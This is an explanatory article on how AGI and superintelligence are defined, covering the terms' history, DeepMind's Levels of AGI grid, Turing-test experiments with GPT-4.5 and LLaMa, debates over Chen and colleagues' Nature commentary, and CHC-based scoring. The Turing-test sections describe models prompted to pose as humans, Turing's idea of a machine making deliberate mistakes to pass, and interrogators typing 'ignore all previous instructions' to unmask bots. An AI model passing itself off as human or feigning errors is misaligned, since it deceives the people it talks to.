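# Definitions of AGI and superintelligence: talk, robotic control, emotional intelligence, and why people disagree

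## What do AGI and superintelligence mean, and where did the terms come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as able as a person across a wide range of tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, is an AI system far more able than people across a wide range of tasks. Several companies have made AGI their goal, and some government policies refer to it, but nobody has settled which tasks count or which people set the standard. Two people can therefore watch the same system and disagree about whether it is an AGI. The journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), pointed out that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities.

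### The origin of the terms

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about how new technology could set off an arms race. He meant AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can work in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples included running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or have any skill the job didn't require. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military". The shorter version sounds like a statement about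 human thought in general, whereas Gubrud was writing more narrowly about machines that could replace workers, engineers and officers.

He also doubted that such a machine would stay level with people for long, because it would not get tired and a manufacturer could copy it without giving each copy a 20-year education. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence", he wrote, "is thus probably to surpass human capability." The idea that superintelligence would closely follow AGI was there from the start.

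Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and the term spread from a book title instead. Around 2001 or 2002 (the participants' dates differ), the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of chapters on ambitious AI projects, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that this title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. His former employee Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but Goertzel disliked the implication that everyone else's AI was weak. The philosopher John Searle had also given "strong AI" another meaning, concerning whether a computer can really have a mind. "General" had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the general ability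 that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel still had reservations about the word, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

The group was reacting against what its members called narrow AI, meaning programs that do a single task. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world's best player but could do nothing else, as an example of the kind of project that frustrated them. Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that a first workshop in 2006 revealed many researchers with similar ambitions who had kept quiet for fear of their reputations. Annual conferences followed from 2008. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that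 the new label was "a pejorative", since it implied that everybody outside the group was working on trivial problems. She has a point, because some of those problems, including game-playing, later helped to advance the whole field.

The book's definition had little in common with Gubrud's. As Burnell and colleagues quote it, an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. The passage mentions neither jobs nor the human level. Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and he and his colleagues fully expected machines to pass it.

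### Generality and performance

Generality is how many different kinds of task a system can do, and performance is how well it does them, usually compared with people. Musser illustrates the difference with two examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else, so it has very high performance and very low generality. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, had high generality but poor performance, since they would attempt almost anything a user typed but were "barely articulate".

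Much of the confusion comes from treating AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as the same thing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains in Musser's article that many people now say "AGI" when they mean what he would call ASI. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the day were already AGIs, because they had generality and that was what mattered. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, replied that generality also requires some level of performance, so a model that will try any mathematics problem but often gets the answer wrong is not yet general in a useful sense.

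### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, turned the distinction into a grid. Its rows are six levels of performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The examples are theirs and date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | does not apply | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
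| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; the best language models at short essays and simple coding | none yet |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4. Virtuoso (later "Exceptional") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none yet |
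| 5. Superhuman | better than all people | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none yet; a system here would be an ASI |

The chatbots of 2023 thus sat at the lowest level that counts as AI. Their makers have long since replaced those models, so this ranking does not establish the level of 2026 systems.

Above Emerging, the percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its written English would be measured only against that of people who can read and write. This makes Competent AGI a more demanding standard than it sounds. A system would have to match, for example, the median translator, the median programmer and the median accountant, and no single person is as good as all three.

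Behind the grid are six principles, which the authors drew from a comparison of nine earlier definitions:

1. A definition should concern what a system can do and leave aside how it does it. Consciousness and humanlike understanding therefore drop out.
2. It should cover both generality and performance.
3. It should require cognitive tasks and also metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills add to generality, but a system can be an AGI without them.
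4. Potential is enough. A system that could do a job qualifies even if the law keeps it out of the job.
5. The test tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even where these are hard to score.
6. There should be stages along the way, like the standard levels of automation for self-driving cars, instead of one finish line.

"Levels of AGI" is a little unfair to Gubrud in applying its first principle. It reads his mention of the brain as requiring a particular mechanism, though his next sentence says the systems do not have to follow the brain's design.

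The grid may be most useful for placing rival definitions on a common scale. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI at Emerging and Legg's own at Competent. They match OpenAI's charter, which asks for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, to Level 4. Even if everyone accepted the same test results, a system that had just reached Competent would newly count as AGI under Legg's definition, would already have counted under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's, and would fall well short of the charter's.

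The generality side of the grid is weaker because it has only two columns, and somebody still has to decide how many kinds of task make a system general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed graded levels of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, reports their complaint that Morris and colleagues had made generality a yes-or-no property.

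### Five blanks in every definition

Morris and colleagues admit that they have not said which tasks make up generality, or what share of them a system must master. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are generally intelligent and still fail at some things. Other definitions have similar gaps. A full definition of AGI has to specify five things: which tasks count, which people the system is compared with, what threshold it must reach, what time, tools and help it is allowed, and what evidence counts.

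Legg and Goertzel popularized a short definition of AGI as a machine "able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do". The table compares it with the much fuller proposal by Burnell and colleagues, including Legg.

| Blank | Legg and Goertzel | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | cognitive ones that people can typically do | a broad set covering ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition |
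| Reference group | "people", presumably ordinary ones | a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education |
| Threshold | "able to do", with no standard of quality | no single pass mark; the share of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty |
| Conditions | blank | the same instructions and tools for people and machines |
| Evidence | blank | scores on private tasks, with an independent check |

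Changing one entry, the reference group, can change whether the same system counts as above or below the human level. A system with mediocre Portuguese will translate the language better than most adults in the world, who don't speak it, but worse than most professional Portuguese translators.

Test conditions cause as much trouble. Burnell and colleagues note that if a system can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, the test measures its ability to search. They still recommend testing the whole system, including the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act, because a bare model no longer resembles what people use. They accept the awkward result that the same model becomes more or less intelligent depending on its harness, much as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Time is another condition,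 since a system that needs six hours to book a flight is less useful than one that needs a minute.

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that some people define AGI by scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), and others by a system's internal workings or its economic impact. Even those who accept test scores have to ask whether a test measures the ability it is named after, which is called construct validity. Mitchell warns in Scientific American that a machine that scores well on the bar exam may not be able to do what a person with that score can do. The exam's designers relied on facts about human candidates that may not hold for software.

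### Jagged profiles

This matters mainly because an AI system's abilities don't all rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, although psychologists dispute why, so a modest sample of tasks tells an examiner a fair amount about a person. AI systems have a jagged profile, meaning that they are far above the human level in some areas and below it in others, so the choice of tasks can determine the result.

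The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts that AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The experimenters called the boundary between these two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier".

More recently, *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. The AI reviews came from four agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the human reviews pooled comments from the instructor and about five students per project. On average, each agent found only about a third of the weaknesses that the humans raised. But the agent with no special instructions also made six or seven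 major criticisms per project that no human had made, many of them about code that ran without error but computed the wrong quantity. Of the 271 human criticisms that every agent missed, more than half concerned the coherence of the argument or the meaning of the statistics. Special instructions changed which faults the agents noticed, but their performance remained uneven. The exact figures are uncertain, because some of the agents' extra criticisms may have been mistaken and AI matched the comments (the researchers judged 7.4% of the matches incorrect). Even so, to say whether these agents review "as well as a graduate student", one would probably first have to decide how much finding a coding error counts relative to finding a bad argument.

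Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on whether the threshold applies to its average performance or to each faculty separately. Suppose a system outperforms 99% of people on eight of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties and 20% of people on the other two. Its average percentile is about 83, well above the median, but it fails if an AGI must reach the median on every faculty.

Strengths can also hide weaknesses. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses something it does well, such as looking up documents, to make up for something it does badly, such as remembering. Other weaknesses may be in abilities that are rarely tested. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) lists emotional intelligence and social reasoning among the abilities that current benchmarks largely fail to measure.

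Much of the dispute over AGI is about which weaknesses should disqualify a system. Under the talk-based criterion, a system is AGI if it can handle anything put to it in words as well as a person can. Under the robotic-control criterion, it must be able to control a body and do ordinary physical tasks. Under the emotional-intelligence criterion, it must be able to recognise, understand and respond to emotions as people do.

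## Is it enough to talk and answer like a person?

The talk-based criterion goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). Alan Turing, a British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. In the original version, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

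Turing chose typed conversation because it draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". He saw no point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh or penalising it for its looks. The interrogator can still ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and the sum 34957 + 70764. The machine takes 30 seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by 100. Later in the paper, Turing says a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

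Turing claimed only that passing his test was enough. A machine might think so differently from a person that it failed. He called this objection "a very strong one", but it does not apply to a machine that passes. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that nobody can feel another person's thoughts either, so people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". An examiner can ask further questions to find out whether a student understands a poem or has learnt the answers by rote, and can do the same with a machine. Probably the best argument for the criterion is that it applies to machines a method people already trust with one another.

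### The 2025 experiment and later versions

For 75 years, no machine passed the three-party Turing test. Then Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that two language models had passed it. Their *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) gives the full results and a longer follow-up.

The two cognitive scientists recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and an AI for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. If interrogators couldn't tell them apart, they would pick the AI about half the time.

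Jones and Bergen gave each language model one of two prompts, which are sets of written instructions. In the basic prompt, they told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied recent news and details of the game. In the persona prompt, they also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included the older model GPT-4o, with the basic prompt only, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the share of the 1,023 games in which the interrogator judged the AI to be the human.

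| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators in both groups that it was the human more often than the real people did, and LLaMa did so about as often as the real people. An AI would also win half its games if the interrogators were guessing at random, but they spotted ELIZA about three times out of four, so they were paying some attention.

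People often quote a different pass mark, that the interrogator is right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was Turing's prediction for about the year 2000 and was separate from the criterion. GPT-4.5 would have fulfilled the prediction even with the basic prompt, though about 25 years after that date.

Five minutes is short, and the typical game had only eight messages. In the follow-up, 205 new participants from Prolific had to talk for the full 15 minutes, and the typical conversation with each witness ran to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the person in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5's advantage over people was only borderline significant, but the extra time did not let interrogators pick out either language model. Interrogators who knew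 a lot about language models or often used chatbots couldn't pick them out either. Jones and Bergen suggest trying sessions of an hour or more, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers, any of which might still expose the machines.

Other researchers have varied the format. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a single partner. When the partner was a bot, they recognised it 60% of the time. This format is easier for the machine because the player isn't also talking to a real person for comparison. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell real group discussions from AI-generated ones, and the length of the discussion made no significant difference overall to their accuracy.

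### What a pass shows

A model that passes the Turing test can take the place of a stranger in a short typed conversation without the other person noticing. Such a model can be used for fraud, and Jones and Bergen also worry about "counterfeit people" displacing real friendships.

It is much weaker evidence of general intelligence, mainly because of what the interrogators asked. Turing's case depended on their freedom to bring up any subject, but they hardly used it. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by the style of the writing, such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation. The few who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions were the most accurate. We can therefore learn little from the games about how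 GPT-4.5 would have coped with Turing's chess problem.

The scores at the bottom of the table are more damaging, because ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o. GPT-4o can write computer programs and translate between dozens of languages, whereas ELIZA picks out key words and returns stock replies. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. If two systems with such different abilities get the same score, the score mostly measures something other than ability. Jones and Bergen think it measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, which would explain how a machine could be judged human more often than real people.

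They deny that the models won by simple tricks alone, since a model that wins half its games has to seem more human than half the people it plays against. This is only partly convincing, because the same models usually lost with the basic prompt. A paragraph about how to behave made the difference between failing and passing, and it can't have added much general ability. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do it.

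Greater ability can even make a machine easier to detect. One of the reasons that best predicted a correct verdict was that the witness didn't know something an AI would know. A machine that answered every question better than any person would fail the Turing test, but it would satisfy the talk-based criterion, which doesn't require passing as human. According to *RogueAI* (2026), few researchers now regard a pass as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense, because fluent text is no longer a rare sign of thought. The serious arguments that AGI has already arrived depend on what language models can do, so they would be no weaker if every interrogator could tell the models from people.

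### Is language the way in to everything else?

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) compares the chatbots of the time with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose. Designers of narrow AI had to foresee each task and prepare data for it, whereas language models could handle a wide range of topics, tasks and languages, and to some extent images and sound. The paper gives particular weight to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from the prompt. For example, a user can make up the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate", and ask for more of them, although nobody trained the model to do this. The range of possible tasks therefore extends beyond those in the training data to whatever a person can describe.

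They concluded that the models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided the task can be posed and answered in words and the result can be measured. Those conditions exclude physical work and anything without an agreed measure of success. "Competent" was also generous, since they admit that the models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. The reply by Morris and colleagues, that generality requires some level of performance, is strongest here. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) was blunter in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placing the essay in a long line of breathless announcements going back to the 1960s, although earlier false alarms do not prove that this one was false. The essay does establish that language models differ in kind from a chess program. Whether that is enough for AGI depends on whether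 the definition requires human-level performance.

Agüera y Arcas has since gone further. In Musser's article, written in response to OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Astra, he calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He argues that predicting the next word takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. To continue the sentence "The square root of 1,764 is", a program must either have stored the answer or work it out, and no program can store the answer to every such question. A model can also call on other software where it is weak, so language gives it access to abilities it lacks.

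However, Musser notes that some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Someone with such an injury would fail any typed conversation, so failing the Turing test doesn't prove a lack of intelligence, as Turing allowed. These cases don't refute Agüera y Arcas's claim about language. Refuting it would take a system that had mastered language and still couldn't reason. Agüera y Arcas adds that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning, so the evidence from people may not apply to them.

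The brain-damage evidence removes one reason for believing him, that language and reasoning always go together in people. The word "master" is also a problem. If a model talks fluently about chess and then makes an illegal move, a defender can say that it hasn't fully mastered the language of chess. If that reply is allowed, no failure could count against the claim, and it would be true by definition.

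### The inference from behaviour

Two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist made a broader case in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, start from the common idea of a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They require breadth, meaning abilities across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. Their reference group is individual people. No individual knows everything or is good at everything, so a machine need not be either, and it does not have to think in the way that people think. Their argument has roughly four steps:

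1. Ordinary people have general intelligence.
2. Nobody looks inside other people's heads to check this. People infer it from one another's behaviour, conversation and problem-solving.
3. It is fair to judge machines on the same kind of evidence.
4. Current language models supply at least as much of this evidence as an individual person does.

The conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning a doctor uses to diagnose a disease from its symptoms. General intelligence explains the models' behaviour better than the alternatives do, so the models probably have it.

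Chen and colleagues offer three levels of achievement as evidence for the fourth step, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals in academic olympiads and solves PhD-level problems in several fields. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models of early 2026 had reached the first two levels, and they consider it unfair to require the third, which very few people reach.

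Chen and colleagues also answer several objections. Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots" that recombine pieces of their training data and so must fail at anything new. An olympiad medal is evidence against this, because the organisers set new problems. Other critics say the models have no internal picture of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one only requires the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. They respond to the objection that models need far more data than a child does by noting that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays no worse than one who took a year. They also dismiss the objection that models lack a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis did not diminish his intelligence.

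### Does it matter how a system produces its answers?

Most critics attack the third step. The classic argument against it, from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is much older than language models. Block began by fixing the weaknesses in Turing's version. He proposed that conversational intelligence might be the disposition to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". This definition doesn't depend on a judge who might be gullible, or on anyone thinking of clever questions.

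Block then described a machine that would satisfy it. The programmers write out in advance every sensible conversation that could fit into a fixed period, such as an hour. Whatever the judge types, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts in the same way and types the next line. All its replies are sensible, but it only looks them up, and any intelligence on display belongs to the programmers. Block claimed only that some mechanisms are not intelligent, however well they perform. He did not think a mind has to work like a human one. He imagined Martians with quite different psychological mechanisms and said that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism".

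Nobody could build Block's machine. Messages in Jones and Bergen's experiment could be up to 300 characters long. With 30 keys, there are 30³⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁴³, messages of that length, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who raised Block's objection to Chen and colleagues in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thinks the size doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that good answers and intelligence are different things. He is right, and the example refutes any definition of intelligence by conversation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig come close to such a definition when they write that a test should be sufficient by itself and should be amended if it isn't, but no change to the questions would expose Block's machine.

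But the example is a much weaker objection to an inference to the best explanation. A doctor can diagnose measles from spots even though red paint would look the same, as long as there is no reason to suspect paint. A table of every conversation cannot exist, so it can't explain a language model's behaviour. LLaMa-3.1-405B consists of 405 billion numbers, far too few to hold the table, so it must produce most of its replies in a way that needs less storage. Maudlin answers that language models themselves prove that an unintelligent system can be small, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show.

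His comparison with fruit is more persuasive. Shoppers can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if they know that many people are busy making imitation apples. Engineers trained language models on vast amounts of human writing, so one would expect humanlike text from them whether or not they think. The same conversation is therefore weaker evidence of thought when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. How much weaker depends on what the model says, because imitation explains small talk about the weekend very well, but explains a correct solution to a problem that nobody has published before much less well.

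In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and language models as comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, and the idea of intelligence comes from human beings, whereas engineers know that a language model operates by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). In his view, that principle already explains the output, so there is no need to invoke intelligence. Establishing AGI would therefore require finding behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

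Saying that a model predicts the next token explains how it solved a geometry problem about as well as saying that a student's neurons fired explains how she did. Both statements can be true without settling whether any reasoning took place. Vannacci's condition also looks impossible to meet, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism. Under that condition, a machine would stop counting as intelligent once somebody understood it completely, and so would people if neuroscientists ever fully understood the brain.

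The philosopher Edward Feser argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) that Chen and colleagues never properly define intelligence. He says they explain it through "cognitive" tasks, which usually means tasks that require intelligence, and list things that intelligent beings can do without saying what intelligence is. Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. Without such a definition, he argues, they cannot tell intelligence from mimicry, just as a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal cannot prove that his find isn't pyrite.

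The complaint about circularity is fair, but the gold example may weaken his argument. Miners could tell gold from pyrite long before anyone knew about atoms, because gold flattens under a hammer and pyrite shatters. They relied on clear samples and further tests of how the material behaved, without a definition of gold's essence. Chen and colleagues propose roughly the same approach for intelligence.

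Feser's main argument is that a computer can only simulate intelligence, whatever tests it passes, because it responds to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. He compares it to a stage magician, whose methods can only simulate magic. But brain cells also respond to electrical and chemical signals, so Feser needs to explain why they can produce understanding when circuits can't. He defends a traditional account of the intellect in his book *Immortal Souls*, and a reader who rejects that account has little reason to accept the comparison with magic. On his view, a better machine would only be a better simulation, so no achievement could count as evidence against him. A machine that could do every cognitive task a person can do might therefore count as an AGI for Morris and colleagues, who consider only what a system can do, but as a simulation for Feser.

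### Are the abilities really there?

Other critics accept that behaviour is the right evidence but say there isn't enough of it. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Will Conner suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues admit that language models do not do this independently. They compare the models to the oracle at Delphi, which only had to answer when asked. The comparison shows that intelligence without initiative is conceivable, but their own standard was almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and deciding what to do next is surely one of them. Daniel Story noticed a similar inconsistency in their answer about bodies. They define general intelligence by human abilities, then call it biased to insist on a human ability that the machines lack. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the commentary, adds that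 they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

Chen and colleagues also dismiss too quickly the models' tendency to state falsehoods confidently, replying that people have false memories and biases too. One commenter pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge ends, whereas a language model's errors are hard to predict. If so, people and models differ in ability here, and the difference would affect almost every task where someone has to rely on the answer.

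The best evidence for the fourth step is from the expert tier, so it comes from examinations and competitions much more than from conversation. Mitchell's warning about the bar exam therefore applies here too. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the same point in 2023, although they also argued that AGI had arrived.

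## Can general reasoning be scored like human intelligence?

Psychologists usually assess a person's intelligence with many short tests of different abilities, rather than an open conversation, and compare the results with those of a large sample of people. Several researchers want to test machines in the same way. An examiner with a fixed list of abilities has to ask about memory, mathematics and reasoning, whereas the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games mostly made small talk.

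The usual list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges mental abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words or finding a shape in a crowded picture. The middle level contains fewer, broader abilities, such as working memory and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The top level is a single general factor, known as g. Researchers identified these levels using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that rise and fall together. If people who remember word lists well also tend to remember stories well, but aren't especially quick at arithmetic, the two memory tests probably measure the same broad ability.

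The general factor, or g, is based on a pattern the psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904, that scores on nearly all mental tests rise together to some degree. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts g's share of the variation in people's scores at 40–60%. Nobody has established that g is a real thing in the brain. It may only summarise many separate processes, much as a price index summarises prices without causing them. The map of mental abilities can be useful either way, and most major IQ tests now follow it.

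### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. The standard is one such person, so a system doesn't need the combined knowledge of every expert. To turn this into a score, Hendrycks and colleagues took ten abilities from CHC theory and gave each 10% of the total.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
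|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | solve a problem in algebra or probability | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
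| Long-term memory storage | recall the plot of a film watched last weekend | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | pick out the rotated copy of a shape | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | transcribe a talk, or repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
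| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability is divided into parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), two each for deduction and theory of mind, and one each for planning and adaptation. In the adaptation test, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and must work out the rule after being told only whether each move was right. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adaptation.

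The total doubled in two years, and 13 of the 30 extra points came from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning. Scores for three abilities did not improve. Neither model could store new information for later conversations. GPT-4 couldn't do the speed tests that involved images or sound, and GPT-5 was slow at them. Both got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The correct answer to one sample question, about Napoleon's main strategy in his South African campaign, is that he never fought there.

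Nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that no system was likely to reach 100% within a year, but without newer scores there is no way to tell how close any came.

The figures are also less exact than they look, because the examiner marks the tasks by hand and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different examiners to reach different totals. GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it outperformed 57% of people. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

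A well-educated adult might not score 100% either. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that full marks would describe a highly proficient person who had mastered every ability on the list, which takes more than a degree. One sample mathematics question gives the first three terms of a geometric sequence as the whole numbers *a*, 720 and *b*, with *a* smaller than 720, and asks for the sum of the digits of the smallest possible *b*. (The answer is 21.) Many graduates would struggle with that, and anyone who can't keep a beat would lose a point for rhythm. A blind person would lose most of the marks for visual processing. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's decision to leave out motor skills so that the test measures the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors".

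### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

Adding up the ten scores allows points for mathematics to make up for missing points for memory. A geometric mean doesn't. To calculate it, one multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. With each of GPT-5's scores out of 10, the two methods give:

- Ordinary average: (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3) ÷ 10 = 5.7, or 57%.
- Geometric mean: (9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0.

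A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage makes its mean zero, however good its other scores are. If that score rose from 0 to 3, GPT-5's total would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average overstates progress. Human abilities depend on one another, since people need working memory in order to reason, and an engineered system is often only as good as its weakest part. Fourati therefore wants a measure that rewards adequate performance on everything, and builds it from a formula that includes both kinds of average:

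M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and when p is −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. For two scores of 90 and 10, the three results are 50, 30 and 18. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results into a single score.

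| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The paper uses 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point above the published total. The 16% in the middle column should be zero, but Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down. Using a thousandth instead would give about 31%, so the 16% means very little. The overall score is less sensitive to this substitution, because a true zero would lower it only from 24% to about 22%.

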